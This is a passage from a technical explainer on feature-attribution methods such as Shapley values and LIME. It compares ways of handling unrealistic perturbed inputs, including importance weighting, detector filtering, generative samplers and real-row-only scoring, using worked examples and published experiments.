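| two standard deviations above | 4% | 3% |

The filter gives every sample inside its region equal weight, whereas the exact weights are concentrated in the middle of the region. Importance sampling therefore matches the conditional distribution more accurately, but its estimates are somewhat noisier.

The effective sample size can also be highest when the estimate is worst. This happens with the ten independent pairs from the discussion of filtering when one feature of each pair is held fixed. The effective share is $0.52^{10}$, or about 0.15%. A sample in which all ten pairs match has 49 times the weight of one in which nine match. Full matches make up 82% of the target but only one in 1,024 draws. If a batch of 1,000 contains one full match, the effective sample size is typically about 1.5, which is an obvious warning. If it contains none, the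 ten or so samples with nine matches share most of the weight, and the effective sample size rises to about 12. A filter that keeps only full matches would return zero divided by zero for that batch, so the failure would at least be visible.

The usual remedy is to clip the largest weights, which reduces noise but adds bias. Computing weights for real data also requires estimating the density ratio, for example with a classifier. The next section covers both. The most widely used method for conditional Shapley values avoids the ratio and measures distances between rows instead.

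### Weighting training rows by the features held fixed

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, start from the idea that a training row tells us about the conditional distribution if its values for the held features are close to those of the explained input. For each coalition $S$, their empirical method measures the distance from the explained input $x$ to every training row $x^i$, using the held features only:

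$$D_S(x,x^i)=\sqrt{\frac{(x_S-x_S^i)^{\top}\Sigma_S^{-1}(x_S-x_S^i)}{|S|}}$$

Here $\Sigma_S$ is the covariance matrix of the held features, so the distance is in standard deviations and accounts for correlation. The row's weight is $\exp(-D_S^2/2\sigma^2)$, where the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The method then keeps the highest-weighted rows until they make up a set share of the total weight. It overwrites the held features in those rows with $x_S$, runs the model on the results, and takes the weighted average of the outputs.

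The share was 90% in the original description. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), which describes the software package that implements the method, gives 95% as typical. Dropping the remaining rows saves model runs. In a timing test in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023), the empirical method took 9 minutes of processor time for 250 explanations, compared with 37 minutes for drawing replacements from a fitted Gaussian distribution.

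The kernel weight never looks at the replaced features, so it isn't the density ratio of any single sample. The connection comes from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)}{p(x_{\bar S})}=\frac{p(x_S\mid x_{\bar S})}{p(x_S)}$$

The fraction of training rows with the same replacement values that also match $x_S$ estimates $p(x_S\mid x_{\bar S})$. In the running example, 98% of rows with $x_2=1$ have $x_1=1$, compared with 2% of rows with $x_2=0$. The ratio is 49 to 1, the same as 1.96 to 0.04. Counting is enough for discrete features with few values, and the shapr package has a separate method for it. Continuous features almost never match exactly, so the kernel gives weight to near matches, and the result only approximates the density ratio.

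The accuracy of the approximation depends on the bandwidth $\sigma$. If we treat the two binary features as numbers and set $\sigma=1$, the rows with $x_1=0$ get 14% of the weight of those with $x_1=1$. Model B's value with $x_1$ held is then 0.87 instead of 0.98, and its attributions are $(0.18,\,0.32)$, between the marginal $(0,\,0.5)$ and the conditional $(0.24,\,0.26)$. A narrow bandwidth removes this bias but leaves fewer rows with any weight. Aas and colleagues select the bandwidth with a criterion from nonparametric regression, which takes a lot of computation because the best value differs between coalitions and explained inputs. They also tried a fixed $\sigma=0.1$.

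With that bandwidth, close matches run out quickly as more features are held. Suppose the data are normally distributed and the explained input has average values, the most favourable case. Of 1,000 training rows, about 159 lie within two bandwidths when one feature is held, 11 when three are held, and 0.08 when seven are held. Aas and colleagues found experimentally that the method works very well for coalitions of a few features, and that fitted Gaussian distributions do better for larger ones. They therefore suggest using the empirical method for coalitions of up to about three features and a parametric distribution for the rest.

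### Accuracy by number of features and strength of dependence

Measuring the accuracy of conditional Shapley values requires data whose distribution is known, so Aas and colleagues simulated three normally distributed features with equal correlations and fitted a linear model to 2,000 rows. Assuming independence worked well when the features were independent, but every method that accounted for dependence was more accurate once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The fitted Gaussian was generally the most accurate, as expected for normal data. Choosing the bandwidth by the regression criterion gave better results than fixing it at 0.1.

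Olsen and colleagues used eight features, with correlations between neighbouring features of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and 1,000 training rows. With correlated features and a linear model without interactions, the empirical method ranked in the middle. For two kinds of black-box model, it was among the weaker methods, behind the parametric distributions and the generative models, which learn to produce replacement values from data. Ignoring dependence between features was among the better choices at zero correlation and often the worst at 0.9. It also did relatively better with only 100 training rows, which gave little data for learning the dependence.

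The true attributions are unknown for real data, so Olsen and colleagues compared the estimated value functions instead. They measured the squared difference between the model's prediction for an input and the estimated value of a coalition, averaged over coalitions and test inputs. This equals the true squared error of the value function plus an unknown constant that is the same for all methods, so methods can be compared by the difference between their scores but not by the ratio. The table gives the results for three datasets on which the empirical method could run.

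| Dataset | Features | Mean correlation (absolute) | Unweighted draws | Empirical method | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features | 7 | 0.89 | 8.672 | 1.540 | 1.169 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.203 | 0.143 | 0.126 |
| Red wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.088 | 0.071 |

Weighting the rows removed 95% of the gap between unweighted draws and the best method for abalone, 78% for diabetes and 77% for wine. Abalone has both the strongest dependence and the fewest features, so we can't tell which explains its larger gain. The empirical method did better on wine than its simulation results would suggest. It beat the fitted Gaussian on wine, which scored 0.118, probably because most of the wine features are skewed.

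A regression method was best in all three cases, with two tied on abalone. These methods learn to predict the model's output directly from the held features, without generating perturbed inputs. Errors in different coalitions can cancel in the Shapley formula, which limits the criterion, but in the simulations it ranked the methods in much the same order as the error in the attributions did. The comparison leaves out categorical features because the distance in the empirical method is defined only for numbers. Encoding the categories as numbers would allow the empirical method to run, but would add dimensions.

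### Weighting by closeness to the explained input

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, use importance sampling for a different target. Their Neighbourhood SHAP keeps the usual replacement values but favours those close to the original ones. A replacement $x^{*}_{\bar S}$ gets the weight

$$d(x^{*}_{\bar S}\mid x_{\bar S})=\exp\!\bigl(-D(x_{\bar S},x^{*}_{\bar S})^2/\sigma^2\bigr),$$

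and the value of the coalition is the self-normalised average. The distance covers the replaced features, whereas the empirical method measures it over the held ones. The resulting attributions explain how the prediction differs from those for similar inputs, and they add up to the prediction minus a local average.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a prediction of daily bike rentals for a hot day. The marginal score for temperature was positive, since people rent more bikes in warm weather overall. With a narrow neighbourhood, the score was negative, which agrees with the slight negative correlation between temperature and rentals on similarly hot days. Trying several bandwidths requires no further model runs, because only the weights change. However, all the scores go to zero as the bandwidth shrinks, so scores for different bandwidths need rescaling before comparison.

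Neighbouring values should also produce more realistic inputs, since a small change is less likely to break a relationship between features. In line with this, classifiers trained to separate real rows from perturbed ones did significantly worse when the bandwidth was small. But closeness doesn't guarantee realism. In the running example, with $\sigma=1$, ordinary Euclidean distance and $x_1$ held at 1, the mismatched row $(1,0)$ gets 27% of the weight, down from 50% but still far more than its 2% share of real cases. A smaller bandwidth would reduce its weight further, but $(0,0)$, which makes up nearly half of the data, is even further from $(1,1)$ and would lose weight faster.

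The attributions for $\sigma=1$ are $(0.20,\,-0.07)$ for model A and $(-0.07,\,0.20)$ for model B. Model A ignores $x_2$, but $x_2$ still gets a negative score. When no feature is held fixed, rows in which both features are close to 1 get more weight, which raises A's average output to 0.88. When $x_2$ is held fixed, the weights depend only on the distance in $x_1$, and the average falls to 0.73. Two binary features are a hard case for this method because they have no near neighbours except exact copies. The method is better suited to data that vary smoothly, though Ghalebikesabi and colleagues warn that Euclidean distances can mislead when there are many features.

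LIME's standard implementation gives more weight to samples closer to the original input, but measures closeness only by how many features are replaced. *Glime* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows that these weights can be extremely small for images. LIME hides each patch with probability one half and gives an image with $k$ hidden patches the weight $\exp(-k/\sigma^2)$. For an image with 20 patches and the default bandwidth of $\sigma = 0.25$, hiding ten patches gives a weight of about $10^{-70}$ and hiding one gives about $10^{-7}$. Only about one sample in 50,000 has at most one patch hidden. LIME's regression also includes a penalty that pulls the scores towards zero, and when the weights are this small, the penalty affects the scores far more than the data do.

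Tan and colleagues measured the consequences on 100 ImageNet photographs by comparing the 20 highest-scoring patches across ten random seeds. The Jaccard index, which is the number of patches that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. Removing the penalty helped a little, while removing the weights helped much more. This fits the effective sample sizes. With $t=e^{-1/\sigma^2}$, the effective share for $d$ patches is

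$$\left(\frac{(1+t)^2}{2(1+t^2)}\right)^{d},$$

which is one in a million for 20 patches at the default bandwidth. Rescaling the weights would fix their balance with the penalty but would leave this number unchanged.

Their alternative, Glime-Binomial, draws images from the distribution that the weights were meant to approximate and then counts them all equally. It converges to the same explanation as LIME, and Tan and colleagues report stable results with 200 to 400 samples. LEMON, another variant of LIME, also samples directly from the region of interest.

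| Bandwidth $\sigma$ | Chance that Glime-Binomial hides a given patch | Effective share of LIME's samples, 20 patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00001% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 1 in 510,000 |
| 1 | 27% | 2% |
| 5 | 49% | 99% |

The first row, computed from the published formulas, casts some doubt on the stability result at the default bandwidth. With 100 patches and 400 samples, the whole batch has less than a 1% chance of containing even one hidden patch. The regression would then be fitted to 400 copies of the original photograph and give every patch the same score, which is perfectly stable but uninformative. The experiments may have used a different distance from the one in the formula. The comparison is easier to trust at $\sigma=1$, where both methods hide a reasonable number of patches and Glime-Binomial still needed fewer samples than LIME to reach the same stability.

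When it's possible, sampling directly from the target is usually better than reweighting. Direct sampling is easy when the target is defined by the number of hidden patches, but sampling from a realistic conditional distribution is the problem importance sampling is supposed to avoid. Glime-Binomial also doesn't improve realism at a given bandwidth, because it has the same limit as LIME and fills hidden patches the same way.

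### Sampling coalitions

Shapley software also uses weighted sampling for another purpose. KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, obtains the Shapley values from a weighted regression over coalitions. For $d$ features, a coalition $S$ has the weight

$$k(d,|S|)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. When there are many features, the software samples coalitions in proportion to these weights.

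Jullum and colleagues describe two refinements. One always evaluates a coalition together with its complement, the set of all the other features. The other corrects for the random number of times that each coalition comes up. If $p_S$ is the chance of drawing coalition $S$ and the software makes $L$ draws, each coalition in the sample gets a weight proportional to

$$\frac{p_S}{1-(1-p_S)^L},$$

where the denominator is the probability of drawing it at least once. In experiments that they cite, the two together matched the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with 5 to 50% of the coalitions.

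These weights determine which coalitions the software evaluates and how much each one counts in the regression. They don't change the replacement values within a coalition, so the model still runs on the same unrealistic inputs. In the running example, marginal KernelSHAP evaluates all four coalitions and still gives the two models opposite attributions.

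## Using a detector and importance weights together

An importance weight is a ratio between the densities of real and perturbed data. Nobody knows the density of real data exactly, but a classifier trained to separate real rows from perturbed ones also estimates this ratio, so the detector can supply the weights.

### Turning a classifier's output into a weight

Write $D(x)$ for the output of a classifier trained on equal numbers of real rows and perturbed inputs. For the best possible classifier this is $p/(p+q)$, with $p$ the density of real rows and $q$ that of perturbed ones, so its odds are the density ratio:

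$$\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)}=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

In the running example, this gives:

| Input | Share of real rows | Share of perturbed inputs | $D$ | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.662 | 1.96 |
| (1,0) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.038 | 0.04 |

The odds are the importance weights that turned marginal samples into conditional values. With $r$ perturbed inputs per real row, they are $r$ times too small, but this doesn't affect a self-normalised average.

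The formula treats $D$ as a true probability, so the classifier has to be calibrated, meaning that 90% of the inputs that get 0.9 should be real. Many classifiers aren't, but one can fit a correction to their outputs on held-out rows. Even then, the odds are only right on average over the inputs that share an output, and may be wrong for each of them. For example, a classifier that returns 0.5 for everything is perfectly calibrated on balanced data, but it gives every sample a weight of 1, which leaves the marginal average unchanged.

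Small errors in $D$ also have a larger effect on the weight as $D$ approaches 1. An output of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and 0.995 gives 199, so an error of half a percentage point roughly doubles the weight. The same error at 0.5 changes the weight by about 2%. A random forest of 100 fully grown trees outputs the share of trees that vote "real", so its outputs move in steps of 0.01. Its largest finite weight is 99, and an output of 1 gives an infinite weight. Accuracy doesn't detect these errors, because outputs of 0.99 and 0.995 both classify the point as real.

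Two checks on the weights take almost no extra computation. First, for each coalition, the average weight over all draws should be close to 1, since $\mathbb{E}_q[p/q]=1$. Second, the weights of discrete features have an upper limit. In the running example the limit is 2, which corresponds to a detector output of 2/3, so any higher output must be an error.

The first check detects a failure that the effective sample size misses. In the earlier example with ten matched pairs and one feature of each pair held fixed, a batch of 1,000 draws with no full matches had a misleadingly high effective sample size of about 12. Its average weight is about 0.18 instead of the expected 1, because full matches should have contributed the other 0.82.

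### Telling the classifier which features were replaced

With two features, holding either one fixed splits the row in the same way, so the same odds work for both coalitions. With three features, different coalitions can need different odds. For example, the third feature, $x_3$, could be a fair coin independent of the other two. If we hold only $x_3$ fixed, the method copies $x_1$ and $x_2$ together from a real row, so the perturbed inputs already follow the right distribution and every weight should be 1. If we hold only $x_1$ fixed, $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from different rows, and the weights should again be 1.96 and 0.04.

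A classifier trained on perturbed inputs pooled from all coalitions can't give both answers. When the three possible splits are equally common, its odds are 1.48 for rows where $x_1$ and $x_2$ match and 0.059 for the rest.

| Feature held fixed | Mismatched share of draws | Correct share after weighting | Share with the mixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 50% | 2% | 3.8% |
| $x_3$ | 2% | 2% | 0.08% |

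The mixed classifier corrects too little in one coalition and far too much in the other, where no correction was needed.

The remedy is to give the classifier the coalition as an extra input, for example as a string of zeros and ones. To make a perturbed training example, we draw a coalition $S$, take the features in $S$ from one real row and all the others together from a second row, and attach $S$. Real rows get coalitions drawn in the same proportions, so that the coalition by itself gives nothing away. The odds then estimate

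$$\frac{D(x,S)}{1-D(x,S)}=\frac{p(x_S,x_{\bar S})}{p(x_S)\,p(x_{\bar S})},$$

which is the weight for that coalition. Replacing each feature from a different row would estimate some other ratio, unless the attribution method draws its replacements that way too.

Twenty features have about a million coalitions, and most of them won't appear in the classifier's training data, so it has to generalise to new coalitions as well as new rows. The average weight for each coalition size shows roughly where it fails to generalise.

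### Filtering and weighting have different targets

Filtering and importance weighting estimate different quantities. Filtering averages over the marginal distribution restricted to the realistic region $\mathcal{Z}$, while weighting by the odds averages over the conditional distribution.

The difference is easiest to see at moderate correlation. Take two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.5, a model that returns $x_2$, and the explained input $(2,2)$. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the highest-density region that holds 99% of the data. When we hold $x_1$ at 2, the value of the coalition is the average of $x_2$, and it depends on the repair:

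| Repair | Average of $x_2$ with $x_1=2$ | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| filter only | 0.29 | 0.15 | 1.85 |
| weights only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| filter and weights | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Doing both doesn't produce a compromise. The weights decide almost everything, and the filter trims only the tails. Someone who chose filtering to stay close to the marginal attribution would lose that by adding weights. So the target has to come first. If it is the filtered marginal distribution and the samples are marginal draws, every accepted sample should count equally, and the odds have no further use. The combination makes sense for a different target, the conditional distribution restricted to $\mathcal{Z}$:

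$$\pi_S(x_{\bar S})\ \propto\ p(x_S,x_{\bar S})\,\mathbb{1}\bigl((x_S,x_{\bar S})\in\mathcal{Z}\bigr)$$

The filter sets the weight of rejected rows to exactly zero. In the running example, importance weights alone leave the mismatched row with 2% of the total weight when $x_1$ is held at 1. If a model returned 1,000 for that row, it would add 20 to the coalition's value without the filter and nothing with it. ManifoldShap's guarantee for models that differ by at most $\delta$ inside $\mathcal{Z}$ also carries over, because each value is still an average over inputs in $\mathcal{Z}$ and the weights don't depend on the model.

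The ratio with a soft detector that Taufiq and colleagues use for ManifoldShap is already a self-normalised weighted average, with the detector's output as the weight. If that output is $D$ for the coalition in question, the distribution it averages over is proportional to

$$q\,D=\frac{p\,q}{p+q}.$$

This is close to $q$ where perturbed inputs are much rarer than real rows, and close to $p$ where they are much more common. If $w$ is the odds, then $D=w/(1+w)$, which is nearly $w$ when $w$ is small and never exceeds 1. A soft detector therefore behaves like importance weighting with a smooth cap on the large weights. In the running example, it gives $(1,1)$ 17 times the weight of $(1,0)$, compared with 49 times for the odds, which is why its attributions lay between the marginal and the conditional ones.

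### A combined procedure

Existing methods already use the parts of a combined method. ManifoldShap filters out unrealistic perturbations, JBshap derives a density from a classifier's odds, and Neighbourhood SHAP normalises importance weights. The procedure below combines parts like these to estimate the restricted conditional target. None of these three papers tests the whole procedure, so the case for it depends on the arithmetic of its steps.

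The preparation happens once. We train and calibrate the coalition-aware classifier, and fit a detector whose cut-off keeps a chosen share of held-out real rows. An explained input outside $\mathcal{Z}$ gets no explanation. For any other input, each coalition $S$ goes through these steps:

1. Draw $n$ training rows at random and take the values of the features outside $S$ from them.
2. Score each perturbed input with the detector and the classifier.
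3. Drop the inputs outside $\mathcal{Z}$, before running the model on them.
4. Give each remaining input the weight $w=D/(1-D)$.
5. Clip the weights by replacing every $w$ above a limit $c$ with $c$.
6. Divide by the sum of the clipped weights and take the weighted average of the model's outputs.
7. Report the acceptance rate, the effective sample size before and after clipping, the average weight over all draws, and the shares of the total weight that filtering and clipping removed.
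8. Abstain if the acceptance rate or the effective sample size is too low.

In the running example, suppose $\mathcal{Z}$ contains only the matching rows and $x_2$ is held at 1. Of 1,000 draws, about 500 pass the filter, all with a weight of 1.96, so the effective sample size is about 500. The filter removes half the draws but only 2% of the total weight. Model A, which returns $x_1$, gets a value of 1 instead of the conditional value of 0.98.

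The share of the weight that the filter removes, here 2%, estimates the probability that the full conditional distribution falls outside $\mathcal{Z}$. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, this share is also the most that dropping the points outside $\mathcal{Z}$ can shift the coalition's value. The shift can be much larger for unusual inputs. With two correlated normal features and a region that holds 99% of the data, dropping removes 0.2% of the conditional distribution when the held feature is at its mean, 2% when it is two standard deviations above the mean, and 37% when it is 2.9 standard deviations above.

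Clipping introduces a bias in the opposite direction. Lowering the limit $c$ makes the weights more equal, which moves the result from the restricted conditional distribution toward the restricted marginal one. Once $c$ is below all the weights, they are equal and the method reduces to the plain filter. Filtering acts on the inputs with the smallest weights and clipping on those with the largest, so neither can replace the other.

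Clipping can also make the estimate look more reliable in the diagnostics than it is. In the example of ten matched pairs, without a filter, clipping at 17 (the weight of a sample with nine matches) raises the effective sample size of 1,000 draws from about 1.5 to 13. But it also reduces the share of full matches in the weighted average from 82% to 8%. Clipping removed 80% of the total weight, which is a warning sign. A limit that removes only a few percent is easier to defend. If no such limit gives an acceptable effective sample size, the batch can't support an estimate of this target.

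Drawing from training rows adds little bias when there are many rows, and normalising the weights adds an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of draws. Errors in the classifier do not shrink with more draws. Retraining the classifier with another random seed and measuring how much the attributions change gives a rough lower limit on the effect of these errors, since both versions may share the same mistake.

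The desired precision can determine the threshold for abstaining. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the standard error should be at most 0.05, the effective sample size must be at least $(0.3/0.05)^2=36$. If the effective sample size is 2% of the number of draws, reaching 36 requires 1,800 draws.

Abstaining introduces bias because the inputs that fail are mostly unusual ones, so scores averaged over a dataset describe typical rows better than the dataset as a whole. Skipping individual coalitions is worse, since it changes the Shapley formula without the reader knowing. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, one can instead report an interval for each score, found by setting each missing value to whichever of 0 and 1 makes the score smallest, then to whichever makes it largest. With 20 features, losing every coalition of size ten makes each interval 0.10 wide, because those coalitions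 account for 1/20 of the weight when they lack the feature and 1/20 when they contain it. That may still be narrow enough to rank the leading features.

### Drawing better samples from the start

Most of the trouble arises because the proposal distribution rarely produces realistic inputs, and even a mediocre sampler can do much better. Suppose that, given $x_1=1$, a sampler draws the matching value of $x_2$ 90% of the time, when the correct rate is 98%. Its importance weights are 1.09 for matching values and 0.2 for the others, and its effective share is 93%, compared with 52% for marginal draws. For ten independent pairs with one feature of each held fixed, the shares fall to 50% and 0.15%. The classifier, retrained against the new samples, would also return outputs closer to 0.5, where its errors matter least.

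For images, generative models can play this role. Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, keep LIME's linear regression but let a generative model change the whole picture instead of blanking out patches. One version uses a normalising flow, a neural network that converts an image into a vector of latent numbers and can reverse the conversion exactly. It mixes the image's latent vector $z$ with a random one,

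$$\tilde z=(1-\lambda)\odot z+\lambda\odot z^{*},$$

where the entries of $\lambda$ vary around 0.5, and converts the result back into an image. The other version uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image in a reversible way and then removes it with some randomness, so that it arrives at a slightly different picture.

Since every patch changes a little, LIME's record of which patches are present no longer works. POMELO replaces it with a number for each patch that is 1 if the patch is unchanged and falls towards 0 as its pixels differ more from the original. The regression then relates these numbers to the model's outputs.

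Ademi and colleagues tested the samplers by explaining a hair-colour classifier on 64-by-64-pixel celebrity portraits. They measured realism by the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, relative to their normal spread. A lower distance means a more realistic image.

| Images | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|
| Normalising flow | 398 |
| Real validation portraits | 413 |
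| Diffusion model | 415 |
| Patches filled with their average colour | 423 |
| Blurred patches | 496 |
| Grey patches | 611 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (no portraits) | 640 |
| Black patches | 717 |

By this measure, black patches make a portrait less realistic than an image from an unrelated collection. They also pushed the classifier towards the answer "black hair", so the mask itself added evidence. But filling each patch with its average colour, which needs no generative model, scores within 10 points of real portraits. This weakens the case either for the computationally intensive samplers or for the score, which may not penalise patchwork.

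POMELO's explanations overlapped better with hand-drawn outlines of the hair than LIME's did. This overlap measures how well the map agrees with people's judgment, but doesn't show whether the classifier used those pixels. The samplers also need training data similar to the classifier's. Once trained, the flow took about 5 seconds to produce 1,000 samples and the diffusion model took about 35, compared with 2 for LIME's usual masks.

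Realistic samples bring back the problem of correlated features. Ademi and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every blond celebrity has blue eyes. Their sampler would change hair and eye color together, and the explanation would highlight both. They describe POMELO as explaining the model and the data distribution together. In the running example, a perfectly realistic sampler would produce matching rows 98% of the time, and the regression could use only the remaining 2% to distinguish model A from model B.

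A detector is still useful after such a sampler, though it should have much less to reject. An average score of 398 doesn't show how bad the worst samples are, and Ademi and colleagues leave explained images that are themselves out-of-distribution to future work. Filtering whole images therefore seems feasible, but reweighting them exactly does not. A flow for these images has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 latent numbers. If an imperfection in each added 0.001 to the variance of the log weight, the variance would be about 12, and by the earlier formula for log-normal weights, the effective share would be about one in 200,000.

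### Making milder changes

Altering the original less can also avoid strange inputs. *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues, 2022) keeps LIME's patches but blurs them, adds noise or changes their contrast, as happens in ordinary photographs. It weights the samples using MS-SSIM, a measure of how similar two pictures look to a person, instead of LIME's standard distance.

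A two-dimensional test supports the general idea. Kleinlein and colleagues drew samples around 50 points of a dataset shaped like two interlocking crescents. As they made the samples follow the data more closely, the fitted linear models moved towards the one fitted to samples from the true distribution. They acknowledge that this may seem somewhat trivial.

For photographs, they compared a vision transformer's explanations for 25 clear images with those for distorted copies. The two explanations were closer on average with MS-SSIM than with the standard distance, whatever the distortion. Matching the sampling to the distortion, such as blurring patches to explain a blurred photograph, helped with the standard distance but apparently not with MS-SSIM, so the evidence for matched sampling is weaker than the evidence for MS-SSIM. Agreement between two explanations also does not show that either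 is correct.

Image filters need almost no computation and no training, but they may not hide anything. If a slightly blurred patch still shows a recognisable dog's face, an unchanged output doesn't mean that the face is unimportant. A detector is still necessary, because a photograph with one sharply bounded blurred patch is not an ordinary photograph, even if it looks similar to the original.

Vu, Mai and Thai (2025), in *EMaP*, choose the direction of the change as well as its size. Their method assumes that the data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input. It maps the training data to two or three dimensions with UMAP, a standard algorithm for this purpose, and fits a flat approximation to the surface around the explained input and around a few real examples of each class. It then adds random noise to each of these points and subtracts the part of the noise that runs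 along the surface:

$$\tilde x=x+\text{noise}-\mathrm{Proj}(\text{noise})$$

The remaining option is a step at right angles to the data surface. Such a step leaves the surface by construction, but Vu and colleagues argue that it preserves the arrangement of the points. If two points at distance 1 each move by 0.1 directly away from each other, their distance becomes 1.2. If they move in opposite directions at right angles to the line between them, it becomes only 1.02. Steps along the surface can close a gap between two classes, whereas small steps away from it mostly leave such gaps open. Vu and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, the worst set of steps along the surface distorts the distances at least as much as any set of steps at right angles to it.

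In the running example, if we treat the features as real numbers, the data lie along the diagonal from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and a step at right angles to it raises one feature as it lowers the other. We can't tell from a regression on such steps around $(1,1)$ alone whether the output rises with $x_1$ or falls as $x_2$ rises. Adding samples around $(0,0)$ resolves the ambiguity, provided the distance weights leave them some influence, and the regression then gives coefficients of $(1,0)$ for model A and $(0,1)$ for model B. EMaP can therefore distinguish two models that nearly agree on the data, as marginal methods do, but it relies on their outputs just off the diagonal.

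Vu and colleagues report that classifiers trained to spot perturbed inputs detect EMaP's samples less often than LIME's or SHAP's. On four sets of product reviews, combining EMaP with LIME recovered more of the words that a simple text model used. EMaP took 240 to 260 seconds to learn the surface for 60,000 small images. Each explanation then took 1.3 to 1.5 seconds, about twice as long as with LIME.

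The steps in these experiments were only 0.001 for text and 0.0001 for images, on inputs scaled from 0 to 1. Many of EMaP's samples are therefore real rows with very little noise added, which may explain much of the difficulty in recognising them. A detector would reject few of them, but passing it would not mean much, because the model has seen little or no variation in the direction of the steps. Such small steps also measure local slopes, so the output of a decision tree, which is constant between cut-offs, would usually not change.

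### Using real rows only

In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2025) object to all synthetic inputs. They count an attribution as valid only if the data distribution supports it, which rules out any explanation built from altered rows. Some existing methods meet this condition by fitting a simple model to real neighbours of the explained input, but they use only part of the data.

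Their own method, DFAX, needs a dataset and the model's stored predictions for it. To score a feature, it compares how common the feature's value is in two groups: the rows that the model assigns to the same class as the explained input, and all the others. With $K^s$ for a kernel density estimate of feature $s$ alone, the score is

$$I(x,s)=K^s(x\mid\text{same class})-K^s(x\mid\text{other classes}).$$

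A word gets a high score in a positive review if it is common in reviews that the model classifies as positive and rare in the others.

Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten datasets of tables, text and images. They masked features in order of importance and recorded how fast the predicted probability of the class fell, then restored features and recorded how fast it rose. The average deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.324 for DFAX and 0.460 for the best competitor. The average insertion score, where higher is better, was 0.771 for DFAX and 0.661 for the best competitor. DFAX was also the fastest method on all three datasets in their timing test, often by orders of magnitude. But the deletion and insertion tests fill masked features with random numbers, so both scores depend on how the model responds to the kind of unrealistic inputs that DFAX is meant to avoid.

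A more serious problem is that a feature can score high even if the model ignores it. For binary features we can replace the densities with frequencies. In the running example, every row that model A assigns to class 1 has $x_1=1$ and none of the others do, so $x_1$ scores 1. The feature $x_2$ is 1 in 98% of the class 1 rows and 2% of the others, so it scores 0.96, although A ignores it. Scoring one feature at a time can also miss features that the model uses. Suppose a model returns 1 exactly when two independent fair coins differ. Each coin shows heads half the time in both classes, so both features score 0 for every input, even though they alone determine the output.

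DFAX never queries the model on a new input, so it needs neither a detector nor importance weights. For the same reason, any two models with the same predictions on the dataset get identical scores. Li and Ting point out that one can even replace the predictions with the true labels, in which case the scores describe only the data.

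## What an attribution means once unrealistic inputs are removed

Like DFAX, filtering can give different models the same attributions. In the running example, models A and B both get $(0.25,\,0.25)$, although each ignores one feature. Filtering keeps the outputs at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ from affecting the explanation, but these are the only inputs where the models differ, so it also hides their difference.

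One formula covers the marginal, conditional and filtered attributions of model A at $(1,1)$. Let $m$ be the weight that mismatched rows carry when one feature is fixed at 1. Then $v(\{1\})=1$ and $v(\{2\})=1-m$, so

$$\phi_1=0.25+\tfrac m2,\qquad \phi_2=0.25-\tfrac m2.$$

For model B the two scores swap. Marginal sampling sets $m$ to 50%, conditional sampling sets it to 2%, and the filter sets it to 0. Choosing a method here means deciding how much weight an explanation should give to cases in which the features disagree.

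### The Shapley axioms after filtering

Much of the appeal of Shapley values comes from the axioms they satisfy, and Taufiq and colleagues work out whether and how four of these axioms carry over to ManifoldShap.

Efficiency survives with a different baseline. The scores add up to

$$\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X\in\mathcal Z],$$

because with no feature fixed the perturbed inputs are ordinary rows, and the filter drops those outside $\mathcal{Z}$. The baseline hardly moves if the outputs are probabilities and $\mathcal{Z}$ holds nearly all the data, but it can move a long way for other models. Suppose an insurer's model predicts costs of 300 for 99% of customers and 20,000 for the rest, and the filter drops the expensive 1%. The baseline falls from 497 to 300, so a customer with a predicted cost of 800 now has 500 to explain instead of 303.

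Linearity also still holds, because the filter does not depend on the model. One can therefore explain an ensemble by averaging its members' attributions, as long as they all use the same region. CAD-Defend does not guarantee this, since it selects samples by the model's output.

The rule that a feature the model doesn't use gets a score of zero needs extra conditions. Taufiq and colleagues prove it for marginal draws when $\mathcal{Z}$ is a product of one range per feature, $\mathcal{Z}_1\times\dots\times\mathcal{Z}_d$, and the unused feature always lies within its own range. Each feature is then checked separately, and the unused feature always passes. Neither the model's output nor the filter's result depends on that feature, so fixing its value has no effect. The same reasoning works for any region whose filter doesn't depend on the unused feature, whatever the region's shape in the other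 features.

A filter that ignores $x_2$ can't accept $(1,1)$ and reject $(1,0)$. In the running example, the smallest product of ranges that contains both $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ contains all four combinations, so a filter based on it would remove none of them. The guarantee covers only features that don't affect whether the filter accepts an input.

A better filter could not avoid this, because any method that uses only matching rows must give models A and B the same scores. If ignored features got zero, $x_2$ would get zero because A ignores it, and $x_1$ would get zero because B ignores it. Both scores would then be zero, but they should add up to 0.5.

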